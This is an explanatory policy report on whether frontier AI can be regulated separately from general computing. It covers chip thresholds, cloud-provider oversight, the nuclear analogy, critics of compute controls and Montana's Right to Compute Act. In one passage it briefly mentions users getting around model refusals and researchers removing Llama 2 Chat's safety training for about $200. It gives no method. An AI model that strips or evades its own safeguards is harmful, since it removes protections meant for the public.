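# Whether general-purpose AI can be governed separately from general-purpose computing infrastructure

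## AI systems, the computers they run on, and what separation would mean

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through control over computing power or information about it. "Compute" means processing power, measured either by the number of operations a calculation takes or by the number and speed of chips. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments took an interest in compute because building frontier AI takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can find a building full of chips more easily than a computer file. Geneticists, film studios, banks and physics departments also use such chips, so the question is whether rules can cover frontier AI without also covering computing in general.

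One of these chips is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres that NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI hardware, announced in March 2025. A GPU performs many small calculations at once. The company's announcement, Gupte's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, lists uses that include running large language models, analysing genomes, predicting protein structures and rendering photorealistic scenes. NVIDIA's product page adds fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. An operator can split the chip into four isolated parts and run a language model on one while an animator works on another.

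A rule on "AI chips" that attaches to the chip governs all of the chip's uses or none, because the same chip can work on a language model, a protein or a film. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of the subject, uses "AI chips" to mean "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases". This report uses a slightly broader definition: an AI chip is a processor, usually a GPU or a similar accelerator, built for the parallel arithmetic that AI training and use require. Both definitions classify a chip by what its designer intended, regardless of the customer's purpose.

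### From the chip factory to the application

An AI service depends on several layers of infrastructure, some much more specific to AI than others. The lowest is the chip factory. According to *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. TSMC also makes processors for phones and laptops. It adapted a manufacturing process for NVIDIA's H100, the 2022 data-centre GPU that serves as the reference chip in much of the policy debate, but very little else in the factory is specific to AI.

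The chip is the first place where AI has clearly shaped computer hardware. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, mainly multiply large tables of numbers and add up the results. NVIDIA's H100 has dedicated circuits for this, called Tensor Cores, and further circuitry for the type of network used in language models. According to NVIDIA (2022), it also has instructions that speed up DNA sequence comparison and the routing of warehouse robots, and it is three times as fast as its predecessor at the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific simulation. It has little capacity for graphics, since only two of its 66 texture processing clusters can draw pictures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 Hopper Compute GPU Benchmarked in Games, Found Lacking* reports that the card, costing over $30,000, did worse in game tests than the modest graphics units built into ordinary processors. An RTX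 card would suit an animator better. Specialisation is therefore a matter of degree, and designers vary it from one product to the next.

Four or eight H100s usually share a server with ordinary central processors, and fast networks join the servers into a cluster. One such network, InfiniBand, also moves data between company databases. AI and other kinds of computing use these same parts in different quantities. In NVIDIA's launch projections, a climate model used about 1,000 H100s and the largest language-model job about 16,000.

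A data centre supplies power and cooling to the computers inside it. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 16,000 of them draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, and CeSIA says frontier training runs often need hundreds of megawatts. Several American universities have announced holdings of 100 to 300 H100s for research, and 300 of them need about 210 kilowatts. Owners at both scales buy the same kinds of transformers and chillers.

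Many users do not own the machines they use. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processing, storage or networking from a cloud provider and runs their own software on it. The provider knows the account, the number of chips and the hours used, but does not need to know what program is running. NVIDIA also sells a feature called confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work from everyone else while the chip is processing it. This is why there is interest in know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require providers to establish and record who their customers are, as banks must. Some cloud products, such as access to a ready-made model, are specific to AI, but rented GPUs can also be used for other work.

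AI programmers have their own libraries, but these run on the same basic software as other computing: operating systems, the schedulers that divide a cluster among users, and CUDA, the platform for programming NVIDIA's chips. For example, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* (2025) records a test in which one H100 simulated the motion of molecules at a rate of 110 nanoseconds of molecular time per day. The test's script requested one H100, one processor core and twenty minutes. Someone testing a small neural network could have submitted the same request. Only the lines below it, which load the chemistry package Amber and start its CUDA version, show what the job was for.

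The model is the only layer that is entirely specific to AI. It consists of parameters, often many billions of numbers, and the code that uses them. The boundary between AI and other computing is unclear again in the application layer above it. A chatbot is plainly an AI product, but a developer may also build a model into accounting software, where it does one of dozens of tasks.

A rule that applies to AI models can target AI precisely, but models are hard to track because anyone who has a copy can make more. Computing hardware is easier to track because it is physical, but rules that apply to it also affect people who use it for other purposes.

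### Training, inference and the units that rules use

Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters; inference runs the finished model. The two differ enormously in scale. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their parameters at every step, puts inference at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) and training at about 6. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes

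6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. An H100 working at full speed would finish the answer in a fifth of a second and the training in about 190 years. This is why policy on compute has concentrated on training. Inference matters in total, since millions of people may use a model at once, but any single use is small, and CeSIA warns that controls on how people run existing models could easily become restrictive controls on general computing.

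FLOP measures the size of a job and FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means FLOP per second, so one teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second.

A compute threshold is a number of operations, or an amount of hardware, above which a rule applies. Thresholds for computing jobs count floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the authorities and assess risks if training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand of them would need 117 days, and longer in practice, because real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

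Thresholds on hardware need a measure of speed, and US export control has its own, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because each such step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies, so a chip earns more credit for an operation on long numbers than for one on short numbers.

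For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the zeros in a table and doubles the rate, and the rule counts only the rate without it. Half of 1,979 is about 989. This already includes the factor of 2, so

TPP ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast as at 16 bits, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result. At 64 bits it runs at 67 teraFLOPS, which gives only 4,288 (67 × 64). The rule uses the highest result.

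The main threshold in the 2023 rule was a TPP of 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than three times over. Its 64-bit arithmetic alone would not have reached the threshold, but its speed with low-precision numbers puts it over. Neural networks tolerate low precision far better than much of physical simulation does, so the measure gives more weight to performance that is useful for AI. But TPP does not depend on what a chip runs, and the Canadian researchers' H100 has the same TPP as one in a frontier laboratory. The measure has stayed in use. US regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, required exporters of AI hardware to state the total TPP in their licence applications.

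A FLOP threshold applies to a computing job, which leaves no identifying mark on the machine, while a TPP threshold applies to the machine itself, regardless of the job it runs.

### Dual-use and general-purpose

Export law has an older term, "dual-use", for items with both civilian and military uses. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. Usage is loose, however. American rules on pathogen research extend the term to work that might affect public health, crops or the environment, and the 2023 executive order on AI applied it to large AI models. The EU's AI Act does not use it for models.

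The owner of a general-purpose item decides what to use it for after acquiring it, by loading a program onto a computer or typing a request to a model. An official therefore cannot list its uses in advance, as they could for a dual-use machine tool with a handful of civilian and military customers. General-purpose computing infrastructure covers the chips, data centres, cloud services and basic software that can run almost any program.

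CFG finds dual-use controls a poor fit for advanced AI, because they depend on identifying particular uses and even the tests for a model's capabilities are incomplete. It has similar doubts about applying them to hardware, saying that treating every single chip as dual-use "may be an overreaction" and that a better system would track what large clusters do over their lifetime. The difficulty is the same in both cases, because inspecting a chip or a model does not reveal how it will be used. A chip could train a model or simulate a protein, and a model could help someone repair a payroll system or break into one. An official who restricts chips to prevent a cyberattack therefore has to guess correctly how both the chips and any resulting model will be used.

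The parallel between AI models and computing hardware is imperfect. Developers can train a model to decline some requests, though users sometimes get around this, whereas an ordinary GPU runs whatever its owner loads.

### Three tests of separation

People who disagree about whether AI can be governed separately often mean different things by "separately", and it helps to distinguish three of these meanings.

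- *Separation in law*: the text of the rule covers only frontier AI.
- *Separation in technique*: whoever enforces the rule can recognise its target.
- *Separation in effect*: enforcement leaves other users alone.

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a control on remote access to chips for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The rule does reasonably well on the technical test, because an operator can look up a chip's performance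 on a data sheet and can usually find out where a customer has its headquarters. It fails the legal test, despite its title, because the wording covers both an AI laboratory and a Chinese drug company that rents a large block of these chips to simulate molecules.

### Four positions

Some argue that frontier AI depends on chips and clusters so unusual that rules can target them without affecting ordinary computing. Critics of this view expect any control on AI chips to expand gradually into control of computing in general. Others would regulate the companies that develop AI and how people use it, rather than the computers. Still others would abandon separation and govern computing infrastructure as a whole, with AI as one reason among several.

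## The case that AI computing can be governed on its own

The fullest argument for separation is a February 2024 survey by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argue that compute is the input to AI that governments can most easily govern, and that governments can regulate the part frontier AI needs while leaving the rest of computing alone. They disagree about which controls, if any, would be wise.

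The case for governing AI computing separately depends on how far frontier training has outgrown the computers that a household, a university laboratory or an ordinary business would own. From 2010, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the GPU computing power a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and wiring them into larger clusters.

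### Four properties of compute

Frontier clusters are hard to hide, a property Sastry and colleagues call *detectability*. They cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s whose servers draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A building on that scale needs permits and a large grid connection, and only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of slides from the International Energy Agency, shows that 19 of the 21 large AI sites under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 inhabitants. However, most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, and a satellite photograph does not show what the machines are running.

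*Excludability* means that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it from the network. A chip running one customer's job is also unavailable to everyone else. Data and algorithms, like models, are easy to copy, so it is harder to restrict access to them. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

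Chips are also easy to measure (*quantifiability*). An inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but has no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team. The last property is *supply chain concentration*. TSMC and ASML dominate their stages of production, NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and outside China most rented compute comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government therefore has few companies to deal with, and new competitors would need years and billions of dollars to enter the market.

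Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate data, algorithms and talent high on none.

### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

*Visibility* means knowing who is building and running advanced AI, and it follows from being able to find and measure clusters. A government could require cloud providers and developers to report large training runs, or keep an international register in which manufacturers and resellers record every transfer of an AI chip. The register would depend on the concentrated supply chain, since few factories could make unrecorded chips near the state of the art. It would show how many chips each owner has but not what the owner does with them. For that, the paper considers monitoring workloads, and warns that a naive version could be disastrous for privacy.

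Because compute is excludable, a government can influence who gets it (*allocation*), mildly by subsidising machines for academics or harshly by controlling exports. The paper also outlines a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices and release them at a chosen pace. In one illustration, the reserve reviews progress every six months and holds back half of the chips customers have ordered. Sastry and colleagues add that societies rarely trust officials with power over the pace of an entire technical field.

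*Enforcement* can be as simple as cutting off a customer who breaks a rule. More ambitious proposals build the rule into the hardware. A chip might need a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, or a large training run might need cryptographic signatures from several parties before it starts. Another proposal would let a chip communicate at full speed with a fixed number of approved neighbours and only slowly with any others. Buyers could then own a modest number of AI chips but not combine them into a frontier cluster. This proposal matters most for separation because it limits the size of the machine rather than who may own a chip. The paper calls all these mechanisms highly speculative and says engineers have not shown them to be secure.

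### How much of computing the controls would touch

Sastry and colleagues argue that controls on AI computing can avoid affecting ordinary computing, and their first evidence is how small a share of chips are AI chips. They estimate that in 2022, data-centre AI chips were under 1 percent of high-end chips (those made with 7-nanometre or newer technology) and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They conclude that AI chips and large data centres make up "a minute fraction of all computational activity".

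The count supports the paper's narrower conclusion, that a rule on AI chips would not affect the overwhelming majority of chips. It does not fully support the broader one, because it counts an H100 and a washing machine's controller as one chip each, although the H100 does vastly more arithmetic.

The other evidence is price. The 2023 executive order called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and Sastry and colleagues say this would have cost at least $100 million. Their inputs are an H100 with a peak speed of 990 teraFLOPS, working at 30 percent of that speed and renting for about $5.60 an hour:

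10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 94 million chip-hours

94 million × $5.60 ≈ $520 million

The published figure is about a fifth of this because the calculation in the paper's footnote is for GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. "At least $100 million" is still correct, because even a customer who could keep every chip at peak speed would have paid about $157 million, and that is at the discounted hourly price for customers who commit for three years.

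The same order required companies to report any cluster in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, if its network was fast enough. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed, far more than the 100 to 300 that the universities had.

AI's share of computing has grown a great deal since 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre logic production in 2025. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of the company's 2025 revenue (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output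 in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. This forecast is not comparable with Epoch's estimate because it covers a single generation of chipmaking and includes the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. But it means AI is becoming the main use of production lines that until recently mostly made chips for phones and personal computers.

For data centres, the best available measure is electricity, which is only a proxy for capacity. The IEA projects that consumption will triple in AI-optimised data centres between 2025 and 2030 and rise by 40 percent in conventional ones. w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the agency's projection for the total. If *s* is AI's share in 2025, then

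3*s* + 1.4(1 − *s*) = 2, so *s* ≈ 0.38.

The inputs are rounded, so the result is rough: somewhat over a third in 2025, and more than half by 2030.

AI chips are therefore still "a minute fraction" of all chips by number, but not of advanced silicon, factory revenue or data-centre electricity. The measures differ because AI chips are so large. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that one 3-nanometre wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips, yields about six of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs. The same wafer would yield several hundred phone processors. A rule on AI chips would still leave almost every phone, laptop and car unaffected, but it would now cover a large part of the computing industry by value. A limit on the factories' advanced output would also affect phone makers, because they compete for the same production lines.

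Recent hardware has made AI computing easier to separate from other computing in some ways. The four designers in Epoch's study used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, by value, and over 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Controls on either would affect little besides AI chips. AI servers are also becoming less like other servers. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that their power density rose elevenfold from 2020 to 2025.

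The central processors that work alongside AI chips complicate this case. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, was making central processors prominent again in AI data centres. These are the most general-purpose chips. A rule that covers only accelerators would miss a growing part of an AI system, but extending it to central processors would make it a rule on general-purpose computing.

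### The guardrails and the concession

Sastry and colleagues do not expect compute governance to stay narrow by itself. They propose five guardrails:

- Exclude small-scale AI compute and non-AI compute.
- Use practices and technologies that preserve privacy.
- Keep compute controls for risks that justify prevention in advance, such as harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
- Review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
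- Provide legal safeguards, including limits on what regulators may demand and opportunities for judicial review.

Governing AI computing separately depends on excluding small-scale and non-AI compute from the rules. Consumer hardware and other non-AI chips are exempt whatever they run, and AI chips are exempt unless someone gathers them on an industrial scale. The paper argues that rules on all chips would be much harder to enforce, because many more companies make them. It also argues that such rules would do too much harm to privacy and economic growth, and would concentrate too much power.

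In practice this guardrail exempts hardware by cluster size, although its name suggests that it exempts particular uses. A physicist with 200 H100s is exempt because the cluster is small. A rule based on cluster size would cover a national laboratory running climate models on 100,000 H100s just as it would cover an AI company. Exempting the laboratory would require another rule based on use, and someone able to verify that use. Sastry and colleagues think that minimally intrusive inspections could distinguish frontier AI from other large computations reasonably well.

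They also concede that consumer and AI computing may become less separable. A developer could in principle train a model on many gaming GPUs, either in one cluster or spread across the internet. In 2024 they considered training across the internet technically infeasible, but they thought a motivated developer might accept the loss of performance. Governments would then have to rely more on other tools. As efficiency improves, developers can also do more with hardware outside the controls, which the paper calls "ungovernable" compute. The paper proposes using the controls to gain time, and using the most powerful computers to build defences, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, before dangerous capabilities spread.

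Controls on compute already miss some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the 2023 order's general threshold. Researchers with one GPU and $200 removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released for download. No rule on compute could prevent that without also covering ordinary computers. The case for separation therefore applies only to large general-purpose models, not to small specialised ones or to copies of models that are already public.

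### Cloud providers as the point of control

A government that controls chip sales has to judge buyers in advance, usually by country and company, because it cannot see what happens to the chips afterwards. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out compute are a "more precise and adaptable" point of control. A cloud provider keeps the chips, meters their use and can stop the service at any time. It can also apply a rule only to customers above a certain size, and the paper focuses on workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The provider would act like a bank that checks its customers' identities and questions suspicious payments, or an airline that refuses to let a passenger board.

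Heim and colleagues give providers four roles and assess how feasible each was in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody steals a model | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and their use of compute | High, since providers already do this for billing |
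| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what type of job is running and how many operations it uses | Likely for large jobs; checks on training data would require access to the customer's files |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends a customer's access | High for a whole account, but not yet possible for a particular model |

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. A customer tells its compute provider that it is training several small models, which the law does not cover. The provider compares this claim with the chips, hours and network traffic it can see, and reports the customer if the two do not match. It could also refuse to supply compute for a very large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government. The provider does not need to read the customer's code or data for either. One unsolved problem that Heim and colleagues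 list is that customers may disguise their workloads.

This arrangement would burden ordinary users much less than a ban on chip sales. A company that rents 50 GPUs to simulate molecules would notice nothing. The arrangement would work less well for companies that own their data centres. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, and Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them so that no company could avoid the rules by calling the work internal. But these companies would then be checking themselves, without the independence that gives an intermediary most of its value. Developers could also divide a training run among several providers or move it to a country with weaker rules, so the scheme needs shared reporting standards and international agreement.

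### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of compute governance point to nuclear material as a precedent. In Sastry and colleagues' comparison, miners extract uranium ore, and enrichment plants turn it into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may be above or below a dangerous level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and both involve a quantity that inspectors can measure.

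States manage nuclear risk largely by tracking material from the mine to disposal, using serial numbers, remote monitoring, export controls and international inspections. They watch enrichment most closely, because enrichment capacity determines how quickly a country could produce enough material for a weapon. Few countries have acquired nuclear weapons and no terrorist group has used one, while reactors have gone on supplying electricity. This is relevant to separation because strict control of a dangerous use has coexisted with a large civilian industry. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some stages of their production depend on a single company, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

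Sastry and colleagues admit that the nuclear comparison is inexact. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them the way they detect nuclear material. A capable model also has many more uses than enriched uranium, a difference that critics consider fatal to the analogy. The most serious gap is that someone who downloads a trained model does not need the cluster that produced it, whereas someone who obtains a bomb design still needs the uranium. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls must come before the release of dangerous models, although nuclear controls developed over decades, mostly in response to crises.

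### The position in 2025 and 2026

Governments have adopted parts of this programme. The EU's AI Act still has its training-compute threshold, but the United States has dropped the 2023 order that both papers used as their main example. The 2026 US rule on remote access covers data centres, as Heim and colleagues recommended, but it applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, not what they build. Like Sastry and colleagues, the think tank Centre for Future Generations prefers tracking large clusters.

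The argument has had to change since 2024. AI chips are no longer a negligible part of advanced computing, so advocates now have to rely mainly on scale rather than rarity. Very few customers use tens of thousands of these chips at once, and a rule with a high enough threshold can exempt everyone else.

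## The case that controls on AI chips become controls on computing

Critics doubt that a threshold high enough to exempt everyone else would stay high, or that officials could enforce it without monitoring everyone else. The argument predates frontier AI. In his talk *The Coming War on General Computation*, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) drew lessons about general-purpose computers from copy protection, the locks that publishers put on music, films and software. He predicted that governments and other industries would soon want locks on computers too, sometimes for better reasons, and would run into the same problem.

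### A computer that runs every program except one

Doctorow begins with how legislators regulate technology that they do not understand in detail. They ask whether a rule will work and what else it will affect. Nobody would ask Parliament to redesign the wheel to stop bank robbers from escaping by car, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Asking for a ban on hands-free phones in cars is more sensible, because a car without one is still a car. Legislators can usually remove a feature from a special-purpose product without ruining the rest of it.

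Doctorow argues that a legislator can't ask for a computer without spreadsheets the way they could ask for a car without a particular feature. A machine that can follow the instructions in one program can follow the instructions in any other, and nobody knows how to build one that runs everything except a program we dislike. Manufacturers can only build what Doctorow calls "a computer with spyware", a complete computer with added software that monitors what the owner runs and blocks whatever somebody else has forbidden. They also have to hide this software or lock it in place, because an owner who found it would remove it.

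Copy protection shows how controls accumulate. A studio encrypts a film, so the viewer needs a program that unlocks it. The studio must then stop the viewer from saving the unlocked film and from finding the key inside the program. Some viewers will find the key anyway, so the studio wants a law against sharing it. Doctorow traces such laws to a 1996 treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization, and says that copying only became easier after it. Sony went further and shipped six million music CDs that secretly installed software on customers' computers. The software shut down programs that tried to read the songs, and hid itself from the computer's owner.

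Doctorow expected copyright to be the least important of these fights. His next example was software-defined radio, in which software determines what a radio transmits. Changing the software on a baby monitor built this way could make it interfere with air traffic control. The US telecoms regulator had already asked for comments on whether to require such radios to run inside locked-down computers. Doctorow admitted that some future programs would frighten him too, but he thought bans on them would fail just as badly and leave hidden controls on computers and censorship on networks.

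The copyright evidence only partly applies to frontier AI. Any computer can copy a song in a moment, so copy protection had to reach every computer. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months, so the controls could exempt nearly every computer.

Doctorow's point about locks applies to some of the hardware proposals that Sastry and colleagues describe. A chip that stops working unless a regulator renews its licence closely resembles his computer with spyware, because a distant authority sets its policy over the owner's objection. The resemblance is weaker for the proposal to give each chip fast connections to only a fixed number of neighbours. Such a chip would leave the factory without one ability, like a car without a phone, and would not need to inspect programs or report to anyone. But the missing connections would hamper a large climate simulation as much as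 a language model.

### Uranium and electricity

Critics make a related objection to comparing AI chips with uranium. Uranium in bulk is used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track it from the mine to the reactor without monitoring the countless ways people use the electricity. An AI chip is itself general-purpose, so inspectors who want to permit protein research but forbid unlicensed training runs have to find out what the chip's users are doing.

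One specialist in AI workloads who makes this argument played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to block only the excessively risky uses while keeping nearly everyone else's work private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. One person's failed search doesn't prove that no such method exists, but Heim and colleagues, who favour controls, also list disguised workloads as an unsolved problem.

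The same adviser supports some export controls and know-your-customer rules, and objects only to more severe controls. Harsher controls have greater drawbacks and give more power to whoever runs them. A regime strict enough to govern the world's supply of compute would put a vital resource in a few hands, possibly at a time when democracies are weakening, and a government could use that control to make its rule permanent. On this view, advocates of drastic controls have to show that the controls prevent more danger than they create. This is a serious objection to a compute reserve or a worldwide licensing authority. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to report very large training runs, which gives officials information but no power to stop anyone's work.

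The uranium objection also depends on who owns the chips. A company that trains a chatbot in its own data centre and sells access to it resembles a power station. Inspectors could check how the company trains its models without watching the people who use the chatbot. A cloud provider rents out the general-purpose machine itself, so anyone who checks how its chips are used is checking on its customers. This is awkward for Heim and colleagues, who regard cloud providers as the best point of control. A provider's independence makes it a useful checker, but most of what it could check is its customers' activity.

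### The surveillance that a licence would need

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to the enforcement that licensing would require. Licensing gained prominence as an idea in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed a Senate committee. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* records that Altman asked for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and that Microsoft's president echoed the call within days.

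A licensing requirement has little effect unless the authorities can catch people who train models without a licence. According to a TIME article excerpted in the R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer thinks catching them would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. He also doubts that other countries, particularly China, would follow the same rules. In testimony to a House subcommittee, published by the R Street Institute, he warned against "trapping our AI innovators in a regulatory cage" while China tries to catch up. Thierer (2022) also sees a "compelling public interest" in developing AI and making it widely available, which means a licensing system does harm whenever it delays a useful product.

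The more places that could break the rule, the more intrusive the surveillance would have to be. If unlicensed training needs 100,000 chips, the authorities can look for buildings with very large grid connections and ask a few cloud companies for their billing records. If it needs 100 chips, they have to monitor universities and fairly small businesses. Altman's wording ties the rule to capability, which makes enforcement harder because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained it. A regulator that wants to act before then has to use a proxy for capability, such as compute.

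Thierer's doubt about China mainly concerns whether licensing would work, but it also bears on how far controls spread, because a gap in one rule creates demand for another. American controls on selling advanced chips did not cover renting them abroad, and the 2026 rule on remote access extended the controls to data centres. Doctorow saw the same pattern in copyright law. So far, though, the extension does not apply to ordinary cloud customers in the United States.

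### Montana's right to compute

Some state legislators have tried to write the critics' position into law. Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov was the first to succeed. The governor signed his bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows state and local government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

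The wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to legislation, which they normally reserve for laws that burden fundamental rights or treat people differently by race. Most economic regulation needs only some rational connection to a legitimate purpose. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, promotes a nearly identical text. ALEC says New Hampshire's version "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government".

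Suppose a Montana county required a permit for any building with more than 1,000 AI chips. The act covers permits, so an owner with a lawful purpose could challenge the requirement. The county would have to name an interest "of the highest order" and show that no less restrictive measure would protect it. If the county was worried about noise from cooling fans, it could rely on the act's listing of data-centre nuisances as a compelling interest, but it would still have to explain why it counted chips instead of setting a noise limit. If it was worried that someone might train a dangerous model, it would need evidence of the danger and would probably have to explain why punishing dangerous conduct would not be enough.

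The act describes the restrictions it covers as ones that infringe "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could read this to mean that all restrictions on computing infringe these rights, or that the owner must prove infringement before the strict test applies. The codified version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), is in a chapter on state actions affecting private property, which suggests that much of the argument would be about property rights.

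The act defines computational resources broadly, as hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks and cryptography, in digital, analogue or any other form, that help someone compute or handle information. Both a slide rule and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would qualify, and the act applies the same test to restrictions on either.

A separate section covers critical infrastructure, such as a power facility, that an AI system wholly or partly controls. The organisation using the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard, such as the AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan written to satisfy federal requirements also counts. The duty is lighter than the one in Zolnikov's original bill, because legislators struck "shutdown capabilities" from the title and substituted the policy, which the operator may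 write after switching the system on. The duty applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act never defines. Spreadsheets and spam filters are exempt, as are chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

This duty depends on what the AI controls, regardless of how much compute went into it. It could cover a small model that opens the gates of a dam, but would not cover a frontier model that writes essays. Montana regulates one use of AI while protecting the computers, which is roughly what many critics of compute controls want.

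### Bills in other states

Few states have followed Montana's example so far. The Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), a tracker from a group that opposes such bills, listed five in four other states as of late April 2026.

New Hampshire's HB 1124 came closest to becoming law. Supporters introduced it as an ordinary bill after the House killed a constitutional amendment, CACR 6. BillTrack50 (2025) shows that it reached the Senate on 17 March 2026. The Senate voted on it in May, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that it went to interim study and did not become law. In February, a Virginia committee postponed HB 1521 to the next session, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as dead. South Carolina's H. 4657 went to a House committee in January, according to the South Carolina General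 Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2026), and was not among the bills that the Local Solutions Support Center considered active in April.

Ohio's bill, HB 392, was still pending in the summer of 2026. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the Ohio House of Representatives' status page, *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, showed no floor vote as of August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* differs from Montana's law in ways that matter for AI. It expressly protects the development of computational resources as well as their use, and it counts AI systems among those resources, so a state agency's restriction on training a model would clearly have to pass the test. But it binds only agencies and local governments, leaving the legislature free to pass any restrictions it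 chooses.

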